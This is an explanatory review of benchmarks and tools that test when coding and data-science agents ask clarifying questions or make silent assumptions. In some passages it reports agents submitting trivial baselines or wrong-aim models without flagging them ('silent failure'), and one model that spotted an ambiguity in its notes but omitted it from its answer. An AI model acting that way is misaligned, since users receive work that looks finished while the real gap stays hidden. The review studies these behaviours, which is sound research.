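| Photo | Contains a cactus | Predicted probability | Yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | No | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0 |

Pairing each cactus photo (A and B) with each empty one (C and D) gives four pairs. With probabilities, the cactus photo has the higher prediction in all four, so the AUC is 1. With yes-or-no answers, A still ranks above C and D, but B ties with both, so the AUC is (2 + ½ + ½) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The model is the same in both cases, so rounding alone lowers the score by a quarter. If the metric were accuracy, submitting probabilities would be the mistake, because accuracy requires yes-or-no answers rather than values like 0.4.

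Claude Haiku 4.5 made the rounding mistake in a task to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed. Without the metric, it submitted zeros and ones and scored 0.340, compared with 0.589 with the full instructions. After it asked and learned that the metric was AUC, it scored 0.609.

### The wrong aim and trivial baselines

In most failures on the missing-metric tasks, the agent either built a real model for the wrong aim, as in the pizza task, or submitted a trivial baseline, such as a copy of the sample file or the same prediction for every row. A language model classified the runs by majority vote over five attempts, and a human reviewer changed 5.9% of the labels.

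The table gives the percentage of runs in each group, before and after the team allowed one question. The remaining runs produced no valid score.

| Model | Suitable model, before | Suitable model, after | Wrong aim, before | Wrong aim, after | Trivial baseline, before | Trivial baseline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75 | 84 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 79 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
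| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54 | 95 | 18 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 59 | 13 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 38 | 54 | 13 | 0 | 49 | 46 |

Stoisser and colleagues add the two kinds of failure together and report "silent failure" in 16–62% of ambiguous runs. They say agents retreat to trivial baselines when a task is ambiguous, but their data don't support this well. When the agent could ask about the metric, wrong aims almost disappeared, but trivial baselines became much rarer only for Claude Haiku 4.5.

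The paper doesn't report how often agents submitted trivial baselines on the clear versions, but the scores suggest that they often did. When it could ask a question, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a trivial baseline in 33% of runs and averaged 0.27, the same as on the clear tasks. If it had built a suitable model for nearly every clear task, its average there should have been much higher. Many of the agents that submitted trivial baselines probably gave up because the task was hard, so the 5–18% of runs with the wrong aim are a better estimate of the harm from leaving out the metric.

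Average scores fell slightly for three of the models, from 0.26–0.27 on the clear tasks to 0.22–0.23 on the underspecified ones. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and GPT-5.4 Nano from 0.11 to 0.05. The paper reports a relative loss of 15–35%, but GPT-5.4 Nano lost about half of its score. When the models were allowed to ask a question, all five scored within 0.01 of their results on the clear tasks.

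### Permissive and conservative instructions

The team also counted questions on the clear tasks, where the agent already had the target and the metric, because an agent that asks about everything would never miss an ambiguity. They compared two instructions. The permissive one allowed the agent to ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative one added that the agent should ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the instructions and data, and that unnecessary questions would carry a penalty.

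Each cell below shows the percentage of ambiguous tasks in which the agent asked a question, followed by the percentage of clear tasks in which it did. An ideal agent would score 100 / 0.

| Model | Two targets, permissive | Two targets, conservative | No metric, permissive | No metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
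| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |

With the permissive instruction, most models asked a question almost every time, whether or not anything was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in every task, so whether it asked did not indicate which tasks were ambiguous. On the clear two-column tasks, 88% of its runs ended in a question about style preferences. Other models often asked for modelling advice or for facts already in the instructions.

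The conservative instruction removed nearly all of the unnecessary questions, but also many useful ones. GPT-5.4 asked about the target in only 33% of ambiguous tasks and never asked about a missing metric. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about the target in 94% of the tasks with two possible targets and in none of the clear ones. It also asked about the metric in 70% of the tasks that lacked one, with no unnecessary questions. The paper's conclusion that agents can't reliably tell when to ask is fair for most of these models but somewhat understates Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability.

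How annoying an instruction is depends on how common ambiguous tasks are. Suppose 10 of a user's 100 tasks have two possible targets. At the rates in the table, a permissive GPT-5.4 would ask for clarification on about nine of those 10 and interrupt the user about 59 times on the other 90. A conservative GPT-5.4 would ask on about three of the 10 and interrupt about four times on the rest. The permissive version scores 0.51 on the paper's combined measure of good asking and the conservative version scores 0.49, though they would be very different to work with.

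The conservative instruction may explain part of the collapse on missing metrics, because it told agents not to ask if they could infer the answer, and an agent can always pick a common metric. But in the main condition, which didn't include this instruction, GPT-5.4 never mentioned the missing metric in its working notes, so it probably hadn't detected the gap.

### Requests that were already ambiguous

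Ambig-DS isolates one missing fact at a time, which makes its tasks less realistic. Few people would give an agent a table with two anonymous columns containing identical numbers. Real tables usually have informative column names, and a real request might have several gaps at once. The percentages therefore don't measure how often agents choose the wrong target in ordinary work.

*PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that were ambiguous to begin with. Its 306 tasks come from weekly exercises for users of Tableau Prep, a program for cleaning and combining tables. Some of the gaps resemble the two-target problem, such as whether "sales" means an amount or a count. Nearly half concern special cases. For example, a rule may set shipping at $5 for fragile items and $3 for orders of $100 or more, without giving the price for a fragile order of $150 or a sturdy one of $20.

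GPT-5.1-Codex, the best model in these tests, solved about 30% of the tasks from the original requests, 54.9% when it could question a simulated user, and 85.3% from fully clarified requests. The 85.3% is probably inflated, because the team also used GPT-5.1-Codex to check whether each clarified request was clear enough. Gemini 3 Flash, which wasn't used for that check, still rose from 53.3% with questions to 74.8% with clarified requests. Asking more questions didn't reliably help. DevStral 2 used over 95% of the questions it was allowed and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25.

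### When newer agents ask

Newer models have overtaken all five models tested in Ambig-DS. The leaders in November 2026 were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These models may well notice more gaps, but the Ambig-DS results can't show whether they do.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 general computer tasks, with parts of each task made ambiguous or removed. The agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 13.2% when it was ambiguous, and 4.9% when the instructions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits.

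Agents seem to ask questions mainly when they are stuck, so they miss gaps that change the result without blocking the work. A missing goal can stop an agent, but an agent with an ambiguous goal can pick one reading, and an agent that doesn't know about a restriction can carry on as if there were none. This may also explain why the conservative agents in Ambig-DS asked less often about a missing metric than about two possible targets.

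How often agents asked questions also depended heavily on the software that connects the model to its tools. Huang and colleagues tested four such programs. Across all the incomplete or ambiguous versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. A model that often asks questions in one product may therefore rarely do so in another.

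## Software tasks that need a question or a guess

An agent that asks only when it is stuck may interrupt someone about a missing file name, then spend a day working on a wrong guess about the goal. An agent should decide whether to ask based on how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a wrong guess would cause.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a request has two readings, and the one the model favours has probability p of being wrong. If the model guesses silently, a wrong guess goes unnoticed and eventually causes the user a loss of L. If the model states its guess, the user can correct a wrong one at a loss of c. A question that settles the matter causes a loss of q, whichever reading is right. The average loss is therefore pL for a silent guess, pc for a stated guess and q for a question.

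The table applies this to the chart of sales by region and to a day-long run that trains a model to predict sales. The numbers are invented, and times are in minutes.

| | Sales chart | Day-long run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is wrong (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost of an unnoticed error (L) | 60 | 2,400 |
| Cost of correcting a stated assumption (c) | 0.5 | 480 |
| Average cost of a silent assumption (pL) | 18 | 720 |
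| Average cost of a stated assumption (pc) | 0.15 | 144 |
| Cost of a question (q) | 0.5 | 2 |

For the chart, the model should plot revenue and state that it has done so, because correcting the chart takes the user about as long as answering a question and is necessary only 30% of the time. For the day-long run, the model should ask first, even if it is 99% sure. Asking takes less time on average than stating an assumption whenever p is greater than q ÷ c, and for the run q ÷ c is about 0.4%.

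The answer changes if the user is away. If a reply takes three hours, q rises to about 180 minutes, more than the 144 minutes for a stated assumption. The agent would then do better to send the question and start work on its favoured reading while it waits.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the user reads the stated assumption. If they read it only a share r of the time, the average time lost becomes p × (rc + (1 − r)L). For the sales chart, if the user reads nine notes out of ten, the average loss rises from 0.15 to about 1.9 minutes, so a half-minute question would be better. If the chart is only for a quick look and an unnoticed error would lose two minutes instead of 60, stating the assumption is still best. Whether to ask or guess can therefore depend on the user, even when the request is the same.

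An answer may also resolve only part of the ambiguity. If a question about the day-long run resolves it half the time, the average time lost is 2 + 0.5 × 144 = 74 minutes. That is much more than two minutes, but about half the 144 minutes lost on average by starting with a stated guess.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody gives the model p. In the plotting experiments, GPT-4o's stated uncertainty did not help identify ambiguous instructions, and a model that finds only one reading will act as if p were zero. Agents may also give too little weight to L. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on vague instructions for deploying and running software, and found that clues about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected their behaviour.

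*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* offers a more general version of the rule. It defines the value of asking question a after conversation h as:

V(a | h) = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now

Utility measures how good the result is for the user, and E averages over the answers the user might give. In the day-long run, the model's best option without asking is a stated guess, with an expected loss of 144 minutes. A complete answer removes that loss, so the question is worth 144 minutes, and the model should ask if asking takes less time than that. A question is worth nothing if the model would produce the same result whatever the answer.

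The formula depends on the same unknown probabilities as the simpler rule. The paper's solution is to train an assistant on requests with known details removed and reward it for recovering them, so that it learns which questions tend to help.

### Five hundred shortened bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on larger software tasks. It started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (problem reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests for the fix, and human annotators had checked that it contained enough information to solve the problem.

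GPT-4o then wrote a short summary of each issue. It was told to convey the general problem but leave out so much detail that a coding agent couldn't solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. One mentions "a method" that fails on a certain kind of input in Python 3 but doesn't name the method.

The team compared three conditions. In the Full condition, the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden condition, it received only the summary and couldn't ask questions. In the Interaction condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change. In the example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method was failing and learned that it was `Header.fromstring`.

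These summaries are vaguer than most real reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally underspecified issues contain code, error messages or steps for reproducing the problem more often than the summaries do. They didn't use those issues because nobody had written complete versions to compare them with. The experiment is therefore a good test of what agents do when a lot is missing, but it probably overstates how much an ordinary report leaves out.

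### Noticing that something is missing

In a separate test, the agent received either the original issue or the summary and could ask questions. A neutral instruction told it to ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one told it to check carefully for gaps before starting, and a strong one said that its success depended on having all the relevant details.

Each cell shows the percentage of shortened issues, then of full issues, on which the agent asked a question.

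| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models were good at distinguishing underspecified issues from complete ones, and only with the right instruction. Llama asked questions about as often when nothing was missing as when something was, and Qwen never asked. Stronger encouragement to ask made DeepSeek ask less. As in Ambig-DS, an instruction that works for one model can fail badly with another.

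The poor results are surprising because the summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the originals, so length alone would have been a good clue. Because the difference was so large, Claude Sonnet 4's 82 / 3 doesn't show that it would notice one missing detail in an otherwise thorough report. The team counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that explored the code for longer before asking.

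### What the answers recovered

To measure how much answers help, the team required the agent to ask questions. They told it that the user was holding back useful details, and Qwen also needed an extra step in which it could only ask questions. All six models solved significantly more issues than in the Hidden condition and significantly fewer than in the Full condition.

With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score in the Full condition. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. The paper once describes the 80% as a share of the performance gap, which would be a different result. If an agent solves 30% of issues with the summary, 40% with answers and 50% with the full text, it reaches 80% of its full score but closes only half of the gap between the summary and the full text. The headline improvement of "up to 74%" is also relative, equivalent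 to a rise from 20% to about 35%.

With answers to their questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku solved 26.8%. The paper is inconsistent about the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. One passage puts both below 50%, but a breakdown of results in the same condition implies about 62% and 55%.

Because the agents had to ask questions, these gains show what a model can achieve when it is told that information is missing. With the neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions about only 19% of the shortened issues, so in ordinary use it would miss most of these gains.

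Some guesses were right, however. One summary concerned how a program should interpret two-digit years. Qwen asked no questions, assumed from its knowledge of technical standards that the existing cutoff was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. The issues are public, so the model may have seen the solution in training.

### Separating doubt from coding

An agent busy writing code may not check whether it has understood the task. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) assigned this check to a second agent, which looks for missing information while the first one works on the code. On a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

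A blog post about the paper's June revision, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of the shortened issues without asking questions and 70.4% with the full text. The pair asked about 68.8% of the issues. An agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of the issues the pair chose not to ask about, so most of those needed no question. These figures imply that the agent without questions solved only about 44% of the issues the pair did ask about, whereas the pair solved 66% of them.

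That is encouraging evidence that a model can estimate p well enough to be useful. But the researchers had deliberately shortened the issues, so the second agent had plenty of gaps to find.

### Which facts to ask about

Some missing facts matter more than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) identified six kinds of missing information in 112 real issues that annotators had judged badly underspecified. They then removed one to three of these kinds at a time from complete issues and gave 700 of the resulting versions to an agent. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

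To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, the team trained a model to predict success from the information present. They calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over combinations of the others. Error information, such as a message showing which line failed, scored highest, at 0.183. Details of how to implement the fix scored 0.098, the expected behaviour 0.057 and external references 0.036. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative, but it makes sense that an agent benefits from knowing where a program crashed.

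The paper also concludes that the most useful information isn't necessarily what people leave out most often, but its numbers conflict. A table lists error information as missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text swaps the two percentages. If the table is right, people do most often leave out the most useful kind of information.

A question about an important fact is useless if the user can't answer it. Few people who report bugs could answer "What is the internal state of the cache manager?", even though the answer might help an agent find the bug. They could answer "What URL appears in the error message?" because they can see the message. In the experiments, a question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer, which is only a rough guide to what a real user knows.

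In Ambig-SWE, DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that the simulated user didn't know, while the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask about the behaviour the user wanted.

### Questions that change the program

In 2023, ClarifyGPT introduced a way to look for questions whose answers would change the program, since some questions are easy to answer but make no difference. It has a model write several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question if their outputs differ. However, the outputs can also differ because one program has a bug, even when the request is clear.

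Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, test each question separately. Suppose the request is "keep the values above 10, the minimum order". One possible question is whether to keep a value of exactly 10. CONTRA works as follows:

1. The model proposes questions and writes two plausible answers to each, here "keep it" and "drop it".
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
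3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven inputs.
4. It keeps the question if at least two of the three programs for each answer agree on an output, and that output differs between the two answers for some input.

The list 8, 10, 12 would separate the two groups of programs because one group returns 10 and 12 and the other returns only 12. A question about whether to use a loop or a built-in function would fail the test because both give the same result. The two-out-of-three vote reduces the effect of a single buggy program. After each answer, the model checks which remaining questions it still needs to ask.

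This applies the principle that a question has no value if every answer leads to the same result. However, it doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Changing the colour of a bar and switching from revenue to units both alter a chart, but one matters much more to the user than the other.

Fang's team tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with missing details, each paired with a list of the questions an agent should ask. Precision and recall compare the agent's questions with that list. The table gives averages over four models, followed by pass rates for the two models whose final programs the team tested. Direct prompting leaves the model to choose between asking a question and writing code.

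| Method | Precision | Recall | Pass rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pass rate, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 42% | 19% | 56.1% | 62.5% |
| Ask or Assume | 33% | 24% | 55.5% | 63.7% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 57.3% | 64.6% |

CONTRA produced the best questions, but they improved the programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, it covered 37% of the listed questions, compared with 15% for direct prompting, and the pass rate rose by about two points. The model may have guessed many of the answers correctly, the tests may not have checked the relevant behaviour, or the model may have made mistakes after getting the right answer. CONTRA's pass rate was about one point higher than the next best method's with Gemini, and the gap was smaller with GPT-5.5. These differences are too small to show that the extra checking improves code.

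Fang and colleagues also built an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that reports the agent's choices after it finishes a task. In 40 small tasks, Claude Code by itself reported 70 choices but fully explained only two, by stating the gap in the request, its choice and an alternative. With the add-on, it fully explained 31 of 67. In one demonstration, writing the code took 40 seconds and the report took another 90.

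### When more questions don't help

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows why the burden of asking depends on how a model asks as well as how much it asks. The paper makes short programming tasks vague, for example by replacing a precise term with a word like "organize". Organizing a list of numbers could mean sorting it in either direction or grouping equal values. In one task, the hidden requirement is to sort in descending order, and a scripted user reveals this only if the agent asks about the order.

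GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the vague tasks without asking questions and 89.02% after clarification. The gap is so large partly because reviewers kept only tasks that nobody could solve without making assumptions. HumanEvalComm, an earlier benchmark, also made HumanEval tasks incomplete to test whether models would ask questions. *ClarEval* also counts how many turns models need.

GPT-5-Coder tended to combine its questions, asking about the sort order and the data type in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about the data type first and asked about the order only after getting a reply. On average, GPT-5-Coder took about 1.5 turns to obtain each missing fact and recovered 95% of them, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns and recovered 64%.

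*Asking What Matters* reports similar results in software experiments. Performance often levelled off or fell with more questions, because the additional answers contained little useful information and sometimes distracted the agent. The researchers trained a small model to ask answerable questions about important facts. An agent solved 36.8% of the issues with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

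In the blog's figures for Ask or Assume, Kimi K2.6 asked an average of 8.7 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 3.1 on the issues where it asked anything. Both systems solved 69.4% of the issues. Kimi's extra questions didn't give it an advantage, though they may still have helped, since the two systems used different models.

Most of these users are simulated and don't tire of answering questions. The best evidence about real people comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, which tested its trained assistant on image generation. In 456 rounds, 76 people described a picture they could see and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The assistant then tried to recreate the picture. People typically answered only three questions per round.

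With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished sooner and got images closer to the original. However, the questions were longer and the exchange grew from about 195 to 267 words, so counting questions alone understates the work each one requires. Like İnan's simulated user, the participants could also see exactly what they wanted.

*Curiosity by Design* (2025) reports that users strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests over ordinary assistants. That is a good reason to offer questions, but it is little evidence of how many questions users would tolerate during a working day.

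### Questions before a whole project

The case for asking is strongest when the work takes a long time and the client won't be around to correct it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 such tasks, based on software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The agent can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but must then build the software without further help. A project passes only if it meets every requirement in the tests.

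The table shows the percentage of projects that passed when the agent couldn't ask, when it could ask before starting, and when it received the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 51.5% for GLM. Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how the tests would run the software. The agent's instructions told it to ask about the required inputs and outputs, and a program with a different interface could fail the tests even if it otherwise worked well. Even so, the gains are much larger than the one or two points in the CONTRA experiment, where the tasks were smaller and a model could often guess what was missing.

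GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67% of projects passing after questions. Claude Opus 5 reached 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60%. The standard is demanding because projects have about five requirements on average. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all five only 59% of the time.

The team also quizzed each agent about the requirements in a separate run, so that the quiz couldn't influence the software. Depending on the model, an agent's code met a requirement 86–91% of the time when the agent explained that requirement correctly, compared with 34–68% when its explanation was wrong.

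Depending on the model, agents misunderstood 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that were missing at first but that the client had fully explained by the end of the conversation. An agent could catch some of these errors by summarising its understanding for the client before building.

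## Listing the assumptions behind generated code

An agent that summarises its understanding before writing code can report only the choices it has foreseen. Others come up during the writing, so a list made afterwards can cover more. *AssumptionMiner*, a July 2026 paper by Jie Wu of Michigan Technological University, presents a tool that makes such lists and lets the user change the entries.

### Two numbers that add up to a target

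Wu's definition of an implicit assumption has three parts. A statement about a program is an implicit assumption if:

1. the request doesn't contain it,
2. the code behaves as if it were true, and
3. at least one alternative also satisfies the request but makes the program behave differently on some input that the request allows.

One of the paper's examples is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution contains four assumptions. The table shows them for the list 4, 7, 1, 8, 5 and a target of 9. Python counts positions from 0, so the numbers 1 and 8 are at positions 2 and 3.

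| Open question | GPT-4o's code | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Positions or values? | Returns the positions, 2 and 3 | Return the values, 1 and 8 |
| One pair or all? | Stops at the first pair it finds | Also return 4 and 5 |
| What if no pair exists? | Returns an empty list | Raise an error |
| Speed or memory? | Stores the numbers it has seen, to save time | Compare every pair, to save memory |

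The choice between speed and memory fits the definition less easily than the others, because two methods often give the same answer and differ only in the resources they use. Here the method can also change the answer, since comparing every pair in order finds 4 and 5 first, while GPT-4o's method finds 1 and 8 first. If the list had only one valid pair, both methods would find it. Performance choices make up 22% of the assumptions in Wu's benchmark, and some of them may not meet the third condition unless speed counts as behaviour.

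### Six kinds of assumption

*AssumptionMiner* sorts assumptions into six categories. The table shows how common each one is in the benchmark's 180 tasks.

| Category | Example | Tasks with at least one | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Whether the list may be empty | 86% | 203 |
| Error handling | What to return when no pair exists | 81% | 166 |
| Performance | Whether to save time or memory | 76% | 151 |
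| Data format | Whether to return positions or values | 75% | 143 |
| Storage | Whether to keep data in memory or in a database | 4% | 8 |
| Security | How to store passwords | 3% | 5 |

Assumptions about storage and security are rare because 150 of the tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, whose short exercises rarely involve either. All 13 such assumptions are in the 30 tasks that Wu wrote for the benchmark.

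A rare assumption can be the most important one in a program. Wu's main example is a login system that stores passwords as MD5 hashes. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, and the system checks a login by scrambling the typed password and comparing the results. MD5 is very fast, so someone who steals the hashes can try huge numbers of guesses. A slower method such as bcrypt makes this much harder. With either method, the system accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones, so both versions pass an ordinary test.

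Recent models usually avoid this mistake. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five coding assistants for a login system without mentioning security. Four used a strong method for storing passwords, and one used a plain SHA hash, which is also too fast. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for models on password storage, while older human answers from Stack Overflow score close to the minimum.

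None of the five systems that Singh and colleagues tested locked an account after repeated failed logins. This omission is harder to list as an assumption than a weak hash, because no line of code shows it.

### From a request to an editable list

The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the code.
2. A model reads the request and the finished code, then lists every design choice that the request didn't require. It gives at least one realistic alternative to each and rates its severity.
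3. The tool links each choice to lines of code. It searches suitable parts of the program, such as the error-handling code, for words from the description and the alternatives, then narrows the match to the smallest relevant part.
4. The user accepts, rejects or edits each choice. If the user changes MD5 to bcrypt, a model rewrites the linked lines and the tool leaves the rest of the program alone.

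The paper's introduction describes generating the code and the list in a single step, but the prompt for the list already contains the finished code. The list is therefore an interpretation of the program, and a different model could write it. The reason each entry gives for a choice is a guess made afterwards. In the Ambig-DS experiments, Gemini 3 Flash often identified an ambiguity in its working notes and left it out of its answer. A tool that reads only the request and the code would have no access to those notes.

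This matters little to many users, because they need to know what the program does more than why the model wrote it that way. Reading the finished code can also reveal choices the first model made implicitly, such as the order of the regions in the sales chart.

*HiLDe* (2025) presents a coding assistant that highlights important decision points in the code and offers alternatives to which the model gave a lower probability. These probabilities don't explain why the model made each choice.

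### Noticing a choice and naming it

Wu compared the tool's lists with 676 reference assumptions and combined precision and recall into a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a tool lists five assumptions for the two-number request, and three of them are among the four in the reference. Its precision is 60% (three of five), its recall is 75% (three of four), and its F1 is about 0.67. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

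The best combination of open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, had an F1 of 0.816 when an entry counted as a match if it belonged to the same category as a reference entry. Under this rule, an entry about returning an empty list can match one about returning only the first pair, because the paper classes both as error handling.

This score is much less impressive than it looks, because four of the categories each appear in at least three-quarters of the tasks. A program that listed those four for every task, without reading any code, would produce 720 entries. About 572 of them would match, for an F1 of 2 × 572 ÷ (720 + 676), or about 0.82.

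When an entry also had to describe the same decision as the reference, the combination's F1 fell to 0.66. Roughly a third of its entries then matched no reference assumption, and it missed about a third of the reference assumptions. The F1 score is approximate because the automatic similarity measure used to compare descriptions agreed with human judgment on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. The combination also keeps at most one entry per category, so its list for the two-number request would have to omit one of the two error-handling choices.

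Security assumptions were especially difficult. Qwen found only three of the five, even under the easier rule, and listed four others that matched nothing. In one invented assumption the paper cites, login tokens expire after an hour, but the code contains no expiry. An error like this could make a user more confident in insecure code than having no list would.

GPT-4o wrote all of the reference lists, using the same prompt as the tool, so its own score of 0.81 under the stricter rule partly measures agreement with itself. The open models' scores measure how closely they agree with GPT-4o.

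Two developers, one of them the paper's author, checked the 111 assumptions in the 30 new tasks. They removed two, leaving 109, and corrected the category of eight. This suggests that most of GPT-4o's entries were reasonable. But the developers judged only the entries that GPT-4o had listed. If GPT-4o missed an assumption, a tool that correctly identified it would still lose precision. The models in these tests date from 2024, and current ones would probably write better lists.

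### Changing one choice

Wu tested the links between assumptions and code on the 109 checked assumptions. A link counted as correct if at least half of the lines covered by the link or the reference were covered by both. For example, if the reference is lines 5–6 and the tool marks lines 4–7, two of the four lines are in both, so the link just qualifies.

The tool's standard method linked 56.9% of assumptions correctly, slightly below a simple keyword search at 60.6%, though its links were somewhat tighter on average. Having Qwen choose the lines raised accuracy to 64.2%.

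Wu then changed one assumption in each of the 180 tasks and had GPT-4o revise the code in four ways. Edit distance measures how much of the text changed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Method | Edit distance | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only the linked lines | 0.24 | 83% |
| Give the model the whole program and ask for the change | 0.31 | 100% |
| Generate the program again with the new assumption | 0.55 | 100% |
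| Rewrite the request and start again | 0.57 | 100% |

Rewriting only the linked lines changed the least text, but it left one program in six unable to run. Giving the model the whole program avoided this problem and changed only slightly more text, so it seems the better choice for now. A user could still pick the assumption from the list and then have the model edit the whole program.

Wu attributes most of the broken programs to changes that affect other parts of the code. For example, bcrypt adds random data to each hash, so hashing the same password twice gives different results. If the tool updates the storage code but leaves a login check that compares two fresh hashes, the system will reject every user. Wu didn't run tests on the revised programs, and a program with this bug could still be valid Python, so the 83% may overstate how many revisions worked.

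### Whether people read the list

Wu hasn't yet tested the tool with users. The length of the lists is a problem: the benchmark's programs average about 11 lines and 3.8 assumptions, and at that rate a 1,000-line program would have about 350 assumptions. The severity ratings could help people decide what to read first, but they come from the same model that writes the list.

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tested editable assumptions with 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. Each person did two tasks with each of three tools. The first was a chat assistant with assumptions that users couldn't edit directly. The second listed editable assumptions for the whole task at once, and the third showed them one step at a time next to the code.

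The team chose tasks that the model always got wrong without help. For instance, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands when asked for the five top-rated Nivea products. Participants left errors in work they said was finished in 13 of 36 attempts with the chat assistant, 10 of 36 with the full list and 8 of 36 with the step-by-step version. These differences are promising but could easily be due to chance. The editable lists didn't save time, though people felt more in control when using them.

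The chat assistant also showed assumptions, so the experiment mainly tests the benefit of being able to edit them and provides little evidence of how much a list helps compared with no list. Participants knew they were responsible for finding mistakes, so people in ordinary use might miss more.

The full list left participants feeling more overwhelmed than the chat did. Some avoided correcting an early assumption because the tool would regenerate everything after it and discard their later edits. Wu's more limited rewriting could solve this problem if it broke fewer programs.

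A list may work better if users help to write it. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no questions before writing code, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from a paper's authors. It keeps the answers in a short, editable list. Fourteen programmers did one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, both using the same model.

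Afterwards, the programmers described what their code did without looking at it. They were wrong about 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. One person believed unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open a paper's PDF.

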